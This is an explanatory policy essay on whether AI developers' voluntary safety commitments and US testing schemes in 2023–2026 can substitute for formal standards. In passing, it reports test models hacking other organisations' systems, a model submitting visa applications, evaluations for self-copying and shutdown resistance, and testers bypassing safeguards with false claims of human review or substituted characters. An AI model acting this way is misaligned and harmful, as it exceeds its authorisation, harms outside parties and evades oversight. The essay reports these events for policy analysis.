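# Can AI companies' voluntary safety work substitute for formal standards?

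## What have governments asked of AI developers, and what have developers promised?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The small number of companies that train such models are called developers, or labs. Since 2023, several governments have asked developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish what they find. Most of these requests were not legally binding, and the companies responded mostly with promises, including ones made to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. People disagree about whether this voluntary work can substitute for formal standards, partly over the evidence and partly because they use "commitment", "standard" and "rule" interchangeably.

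### Promises, standards and laws

Smoke alarms illustrate the difference between a promise, a standard and a law. A landlord makes a promise by telling a new tenant that the flat will always have a working alarm. If the alarm turns out to be dead, the tenant can complain, warn the neighbours or move out. Separately, engineers at a standards body have written a standard that specifies how much smoke should set an alarm off, how loud it should sound and how a laboratory should check both. Nobody has to follow the standard, but a tenant who sees the mark on the box knows what "working" means and can compare two makers' alarms. Under a law, the council can fine a landlord who never fitted an alarm.

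A promise, a standard and a law can each exist without the others. A landlord can keep a promise to install an alarm by installing one too quiet to wake anyone. If lawmakers require a "working" alarm without citing a standard, landlords and inspectors will argue over what "working" means.

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made at a government's request, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A formal standard is a shared written specification, issued by a recognised body, for measuring something, managing it or judging whether it is acceptable. A binding rule is a legal requirement that an authority can enforce, and it may or may not refer to a formal standard.

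Developers have promised to do evaluations and red teaming and to publish safety frameworks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed, scored set of questions about laboratory virology. In red teaming, testers try to make the model fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing weapon instructions out of it under the pretence of writing a novel. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body), divides such a document into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

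An external audit is a check by someone outside the company that its controls exist and work. It is easily confused with external red teaming, in which outsiders try to break a model. Red teaming can reveal flaws in the model but may show nothing about whether the company secured its servers or acted on the testers' findings.

### The commitments to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The seven, as listed by Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In condensed form, the companies undertook to:

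1. red-team their models, using people inside and outside the company, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. invest in security against hackers and insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it);
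4. give outsiders an incentive, such as a bounty, to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell AI-generated audio and images from the rest, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

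These commitments differ in how far an outsider could check them. An outsider can see whether a company has published a report on a new model or set up a bounty programme. Promises to "invest", "prioritise" or "work toward" something are harder to check because the text attaches no amounts to them. Even the red-teaming commitment, which includes a fairly detailed list of dangers to look for (such as whether a model can copy itself), sets no minimum number of testers, no minimum time and no result that would count as a failure. The drafters explained that the testing of models was "an open area of scientific inquiry".

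Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI shortly after the announcement, pointed to what seems a more serious gap, which is that nothing in the list explicitly connects the results of red teaming to the decision to release a model. The preamble includes a general duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight items turns that duty into a step in the process. A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the numbered commitments.

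Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this lets a developer slightly behind the leader release a very strong model that the promises don't cover. McKay's *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* lists the companies that joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight items, but its scope depends on the company's own best model instead of the industry's, which is stricter for a company that trails the field. The September text is softer on red teaming, where testers give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case".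 Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

In both versions, the companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...", so they were a stopgap on their own terms. The White House went further in the July preamble, calling them only a first step towards binding obligations and adding that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow.

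But the clause doesn't specify a date, which country's regulations would count, or who decides whether a new rule covers "substantially the same issues". If no such rule is adopted, the stopgap continues. Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to tell whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation.

In the second of the 2023 commitments, the companies also agreed to set up or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards for frontier safety. The text gave as examples the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and "future standards" for red teaming. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims include standardised evaluations. The choice between voluntary work and formal standards is therefore less stark than it can sound, because the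 companies volunteered to help produce standards. However, they cannot be held to adopting red-teaming standards that nobody has written yet.

### Britain's request and the Seoul commitments

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked companies to set out their own policies instead of giving them a list of promises to accept. The request covered nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), including "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as a company's models become more capable. The companies published their answers on 27 October, the same day the government published its own account of promising practice in the nine areas. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists the respondents, the same seven firms that had gone to the White House in July. The minister welcomed the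 policies because they would let the public scrutinise what the companies did. This is a real improvement on having nothing to read, but companies that describe their own policies also choose what the public can scrutinise.

The next summit, in Seoul, combined the two approaches. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories. The nine American signatories were the seven firms from the first White House round, plus IBM and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signatories repeated all eight White House items nearly word for word,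 calling them "current best practices". Each also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This is the easiest to check of the promises described here, because it requires a specific document by a set date.

The text is fairly specific about what goes into a framework. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. A hypothetical threshold might be that a model can take someone with no scientific training most of the way to a working biological weapon. The company explains which safeguards would keep the risk below that level, such as changing the model's behavior or securing its weights. It also writes down in advance what it will do if a model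 reaches the threshold anyway. If no safeguard is enough, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In principle this closes the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found, because a bad test result now has a consequence for release. Its effect in practice depends on who makes the judgements, and at nearly every step that is the company. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may revise its whole approach if it tells the public and gives reasons. It may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share more with trusted actors. A note at the end includes the requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds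 have been breached", but does not specify who would assess this.

In the last of the Seoul undertakings, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. A company could therefore comply by reporting that outsiders take no part. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, but they do not promise an external audit, which would check the company and not just its models.

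Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul signatories in February 2025, in the week before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, but seventeen Chinese companies made a domestic set of commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these strongly similar to the Seoul commitments, including on red teaming for severe threats. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

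### The Dumfries House Principles

By the autumn of 2026, developers were making promises on both sides of the Atlantic. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, and American and British government bodies had agreements with developers under which they were testing some models before release. Also in September, King Charles III met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then drafted a text in confidential talks with participants and published it on 4 December.

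Constantin (2026) paraphrases all ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. According to the principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress and must serve people and the environment. Other principles are that caution at the frontier is common sense, that nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. They also state that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

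It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says only that participants from those companies and others contributed to the text. The foundation also says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Hassabis, quoted in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

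That may well be worth doing, but the announcement offers much less to check than the Seoul commitments because it sets no deadline and doesn't ask each company to produce a document. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and then listed what engineers would still have to do, including settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and how to test, verify and monitor it. Technical standards ordinarily cover much of that list.

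### Three questions for the evidence

Whether voluntary safety work can substitute for formal standards is too broad a question to answer directly from the evidence. It helps to ask first whether companies kept their promises. That is mostly easy to check when a promise has a deadline, such as publishing a framework before the French summit, but it may be impossible to determine when a company promised only to "prioritise" something.

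A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. The White House text describes robust red teaming as essential for building successful products, and if that is right, companies would have done a fair amount of it without being asked. It therefore also matters whether the promises changed decisions that cost money. The useful cases are those where safety conflicted with revenue, such as when a company had to delay a launch or give up a product, and where there is some way of guessing what it would have done without the promise.

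The hardest of the three questions is whether any of this made AI systems safer, because answering it requires comparing how safe different models are, and developers have no agreed way of measuring that. A developer could keep its word at real expense and still miss a danger because its tests were poor. Systems could also become safer for reasons unrelated to promises, such as customers refusing to buy unreliable ones.

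## How does the voluntary arrangement in the United States work in 2026?

The United States has three voluntary federal schemes for frontier models in 2026. A government centre tests models under agreements with five developers. A June executive order lets developers show security agencies their most capable models shortly before release. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to strengthen their internal controls and let an outsider check them. The schemes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, possibly because they began at different times and for different reasons.

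### Testing by CAISI

The oldest scheme dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute planned to send both companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations.

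In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered agreements on 5 May 2026. Meta, which signed the White House accord in September, was not among the five companies with agreements.

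CAISI tests models for capabilities and risks that bear on national security. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Because a finished product refuses many dangerous requests, these versions better show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

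By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement does not name the models or give results, and it mentions no duty to publish results. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) does report one example, in which testers got round Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters, and Anthropic fixed both flaws. So the testing can make a model harder to misuse, at least when the developer agrees with the finding and can fix the flaw easily.

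CAISI cannot block a release. NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, informing the government about AI capabilities and "driving voluntary product improvements". If testers found something alarming, they could tell the developer and the rest of the government, and the developer would decide what to do.

The centre's position is also weak. SecureWorld noted that it has no permanent legal standing. It lost a director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic.

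### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a second route for examining models before release. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. A May draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

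The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can do things like break into computer systems. Officials use the benchmark to set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

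A developer can ask the government whether the order covers a model in development. If it does, the developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive it after that period but before the public. A power company might be a partner so that it can find security flaws in its own software before attackers can use the same model to look for them. The order sets no interval between release to these partners and public release.

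The order contains no penalty for a developer who does not participate. It also states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described the order as giving the government no authority to approve or block launches.

The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

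On 3 August the White House announced that officials had finished the framework on time but that it would not be published. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Although the framework itself is unclassified, an official told reporters that the government didn't have to "broadcast" it, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that they asked for developers to stay free to run A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

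What else the public knows comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected their accounts two days after officials presented the framework to companies:

- It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions.
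- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be left out.

The limit on employees' access is more demanding than anything in the order. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it, and most governance proposals don't address that period. If the accounts are right, a participating company would lose some use of its best model for up to a month.

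The reported exclusion of open-weight models is hard to justify by risk. A company can withdraw a closed model after a bad discovery, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Nolan also pointed out that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. (A voluntary American review would probably not have reached Chinese developers in any case.)

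### The White House accord

Over the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The accord followed at the end of September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The text is under 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its four "layers":

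1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
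4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes these as measures that companies training and deploying frontier models "should establish". This wording is advisory, although the signatories also committed to the measures and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

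Unlike the 2023 and Seoul commitments, the accord includes a promise of an external audit. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with modest controls that work perfectly would pass. The four layers also require the company to fix problems but include no provision for problems it can't fix. They have no counterpart to the Seoul undertaking not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce far enough.

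The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed. Microsoft therefore has no obligations under the accord, though it does have a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta signed the accord but has no testing agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the accord's steps were things the companies already did or had promised.

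A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, is responsible for the accord. Its first act, in October, was to tell companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their models. It acted because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

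The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". One of them is building a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a company that notified the government late or did not fix a problem adequately.

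The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance.

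These dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they leave the audit itself almost entirely open. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The published commitments don't mention who qualifies as an auditor, or whether the government or the public will see the findings. The order of events is also a little odd, because companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. A board committee that meets on the target date may have neither a finished audit nor any experience of the standards to review.

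### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer with a CAISI agreement has also signed the accord. In the spring of 2027, after all these deadlines have passed, it trains a closed model that turns out to be very good at breaking into corporate networks. The table shows how the federal arrangement would apply to the model. It leaves out state and foreign law and assumes the developer takes every voluntary step.

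| Step | Who checks | Who sees the result | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Check of internal controls | The internal team | Managers and the board committee | The developer |
| External audit, at a time the developer and auditor choose | An auditor the developer hires | The board committee; nobody else need see it | The developer |
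| CAISI testing | CAISI, perhaps with other agencies | The developer and the government | The developer |
| Decision on whether the model is "covered" | The NSA director | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | Nobody; the decision only classifies the model |
| Review of up to 30 days | Officials from several agencies | The government; what the developer learns is not public | The developer, perhaps under official pressure |
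| Early access | Trusted partners | The partners, and whoever they tell | The developer |
| Public release | Users and independent researchers | The public | The developer |

Several people outside the company, including some of the government's best-informed security specialists, may look at this model before its public release, but only the developer can stop the launch. A new model would have received much less scrutiny in early 2023.

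Suppose CAISI's testers conclude that the model could take over a hospital's network without human help. The developer thinks a filter on suspicious requests will solve the problem, but the testers have already got past the filter twice. Officials can argue with the developer or call its chief executive, but it can still launch the next morning without breaking the CAISI agreement or the order. It could plausibly claim to have kept the accord too, because the filter was a response to the problem and the accord doesn't specify who judges whether a fix is good enough. The public would learn of the disagreement only if someone chose to disclose it.

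The external audit might not help either, because it assesses whether the company's controls work in general, and its timing isn't tied to the launch of any particular model. The auditor could deliver a careful and critical report months after a model went on sale.

### Where the critics and defenders disagree

Secrecy has drawn the broadest criticism. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the August framework in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted oversight in a civilian agency where people could question it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

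There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology acknowledged. That argument doesn't apply to the framework, which the government hasn't classified. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators sensibly asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked who decides that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal.

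Critics also disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke the accord, and said its most potent tool, an audit, would not stop incidents, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were devising behind closed doors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes a milder version of this view, saying the June order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture".

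Both complaints can be true, because the government's power over developers mostly lies outside these three schemes. It buys their products, funds research and controls exports, so an official who cannot forbid a launch may still be able to penalize the developer for it. But nothing requires the government to use that power for safety. According to SecureWorld, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". In that case the government used its power to push for fewer restrictions on a model. Companies therefore can't know what the government will informally press them to do, and the public can't count on it to press for caution.

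Smaller developers worry instead that the arrangement favors large companies. Three large companies commented on the draft framework, and only a handful of companies attended when officials presented it. Big developers also already have security teams and contacts in Washington. Open-weight models are exempt from review, but some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". How serious this problem is depends on whether buyers start to treat the review as a mark of quality, and it is too early to know.

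The December deadlines did nothing to solve the problem of how auditors are chosen. The developer picks the auditor and, unless someone arranges otherwise, pays the bill and can choose another firm the next year. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That isn't quite right about the external audit, which an outside firm will carry out, although the developer chooses that firm.

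The main argument for the arrangement is its speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, and officials finished the August framework in 60 days. The arrangement is also flexible, which matters because models' capabilities change within months, and CAISI can change its tests without new legislation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

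The voluntary arrangement moved quickly partly because it left out the parts that take longest to agree on, such as what counts as adequate control and what happens after a failed check. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Defenders can answer that those parts may come later. The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) similarly describes the June order as a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. This limited claim seems plausible, because officials who have spent a year testing unreleased models, and companies that have had to find an auditor, will know more about how to write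 a workable law than they did before.

But this foundation may go unused. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump promised on the day he signed the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology, while his adviser David Sacks treated the agreement as the companies "accepting responsibility". The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the companies' last deadline. By then its members could compare six sets of internal standards, if they ask for them and the companies agree to share them.

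## Why do developers treat safety as an industry problem and still answer government requests?

Six companies signed the White House accord and five developers agreed to give CAISI their models, though no federal law required either. The companies kept control over what to test and when to launch. In their own documents, developers justify this arrangement with arguments about knowledge, speed and competition. They also have commercial and political reasons, which those documents mention less often.

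### The reasons developers give

The company that trains a model usually knows it best, because its staff can use the model before anyone else does and often build the tests themselves. Anthropic says in *Policy*, a web page on its approach to regulation, that it has "a front-row seat" to the technology.

This is a good reason to involve companies in safety testing, but not to let them do it alone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists US government resources that no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing environments. A company that tests whether its model helps with nerve agents may not know which details a real weapons programme would be missing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that the government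 lacks access to models, current testing methods and the developers' talent, but could acquire all of them. The companies' advantage in expertise therefore depends partly on how much governments choose to spend.

Developers also argue that their methods change faster than rules can. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says policymaking "was built for a slower world". The company's own safety framework has changed more often than Congress could amend a statute. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

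But a statute can direct an agency to write the details of a test and keep them current. Khan points out that an American agency revising binding requirements must give notice, take comments and explain each change. This is slower than a company editing its own policy, but it lets outsiders object before the agency weakens a requirement. A company doesn't have to give them that chance.

The argument for treating safety as a problem for the whole industry rests on competition. If a developer spends two months making its model refuse to help with biological weapons, while a rival releases an equally capable model without doing so, anyone who wants that help will use the rival's model. The careful company has lost two months of sales, and the public is hardly any safer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, describes the same pressure, in which rivals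 can undercut companies that spend on safety, so voluntary commitments tend to erode.

If that is right, developers need a way to make their rivals take equal care. An industry body can persuade its members, but it can't compel a company that stays out. Anthropic accepts this on its policy page, writing that the technology "should not be governed by the industry alone" and that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. The argument from competition therefore supports regulation, at least for developers who take it seriously.

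### Anthropic's answer to the British government

In 2023, Britain asked seven companies for their safety policies in nine areas, including red teaming and evaluation. In response to that part of the request, Anthropic mostly described work it had already done. It had hired a third party to test its model for misuse relevant to national security. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested Anthropic's systems for abilities such as gathering resources, making copies of themselves and becoming hard to shut down. A Stanford benchmarking project had also evaluated them.

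Anthropic also said it had given away costly red-teaming material to encourage a "race to the top". In such a race, one developer publicly does something useful for safety, and others copy it because it is cheap or because customers and officials come to expect it. Even the least careful company then does more than it would have done alone. As evidence, Anthropic reported that other developers had been downloading its data to make their systems safer, and that one dataset had hundreds of thousands of downloads.

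The downloads show that people wanted the data, but not whether anyone's model became harder to misuse. A rival can also use a free dataset at almost no cost, whereas matching a two-month delay costs two months of sales. The race may therefore work well for cheap precautions and badly for expensive ones.

In its 2023 reply, Anthropic acknowledged that reliable evaluations are hard to build. It asked for more funding so that NIST could take "a more central role" in testing, and wrote that democratic governments should do more in this area. But its answer on red teaming proposed no test result that would allow a government to stop a release, which left that decision with the company.

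Anthropic had also helped to shape what governments asked for. It told the British government that it had supported including red teaming in the White House commitments that July. So at least some of these requests went to companies that had already said what they were willing to do.

### What companies gain by saying yes

A reputation for safety helps a developer sell to cautious customers, recruit staff who worry about the technology and get a hearing from officials. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic has argued for years that leading in AI gives it access to policymakers in Washington, whom it can press for adequate policy. That access is also useful to a company with ordinary commercial aims, so outsiders can't infer much about a company's motives from it.

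Governments are also customers. Anthropic has provided its Claude models to all three branches of the US government and built a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website. A government customer can turn hostile, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

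OpenAI's blueprint would have federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation. This is a sensible precaution for a government, and it would also favour developers whose models CAISI already tests, including OpenAI, in government sales.

Companies that adopt safety practices early can see those practices become law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency, it said that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from those developers and forces the others to catch up. The argument from competition supports such a law, but a company would also want one if its main aim were to burden competitors.

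David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", took the second view in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. SB 53 fits the charge poorly in one respect, because it exempts startups and smaller companies. Khan's warning about the OpenAI blueprint is narrower and more convincing. She compares its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the incumbents at the frontier.

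### How voluntary measures can head off a law

The remaining motive is to avoid stricter rules. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of firms that regulate themselves to prevent legislation. The firms first choose their voluntary measures, and campaigners then decide whether organising for a law is worth the effort. If the voluntary measures are good enough, the campaigners don't organise.

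Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigners would have to spend 4 to win it, for a net gain of 6. If companies volunteer measures worth 5, the campaign goes ahead, because 6 is more than 5. If they volunteer measures worth 6.1, the campaigners do better by dropping the campaign.

The public is then slightly better off, with 6.1 instead of 6. The companies also gain if measures worth 6.1 cost them less than a law worth 10 would have. Even an entirely cynical company may therefore do some good.

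How much good voluntary measures do depends on the threat of a law. If winning the law cost campaigners 9, its net value would be only 1, and voluntary measures worth 1.1 would be enough to stop them. In the model, companies that face no prospect of a law have no reason to volunteer anything. The White House accord fits this pattern, since it followed a summer in which models broke into other organisations' systems and a law became easier to campaign for. But the timing would also fit if the incidents simply frightened the executives.

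Now suppose campaigners believe the measures are worth 6.1 when they are really worth 2. They make the same comparison as before and stop campaigning. The public gets 2, when the campaign would have left it with 6. The companies have provided less safety than they advertised, and nobody may notice the mistake until something goes wrong.

If campaigners could check, they would see that the measures were worth 2 and keep campaigning. The companies would expect this, so they would gain nothing by bluffing and would have to offer measures really worth more than 6. The case for letting voluntary measures replace a law therefore depends on someone outside the companies being able to tell measures worth 6.1 from measures worth 2.

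Honest companies also need that outsider. Suppose campaigners can't check a promise and think it equally likely to be real or hollow, with a hollow promise worth 2 to them. A promise of 6.1 is then worth 4.05 to them on average, and they keep campaigning because they would stop only for an average above 6. To reach that, the companies would have to promise more than 10. An honest industry would then be giving up as much as the law would have required, so it would have little reason to volunteer.

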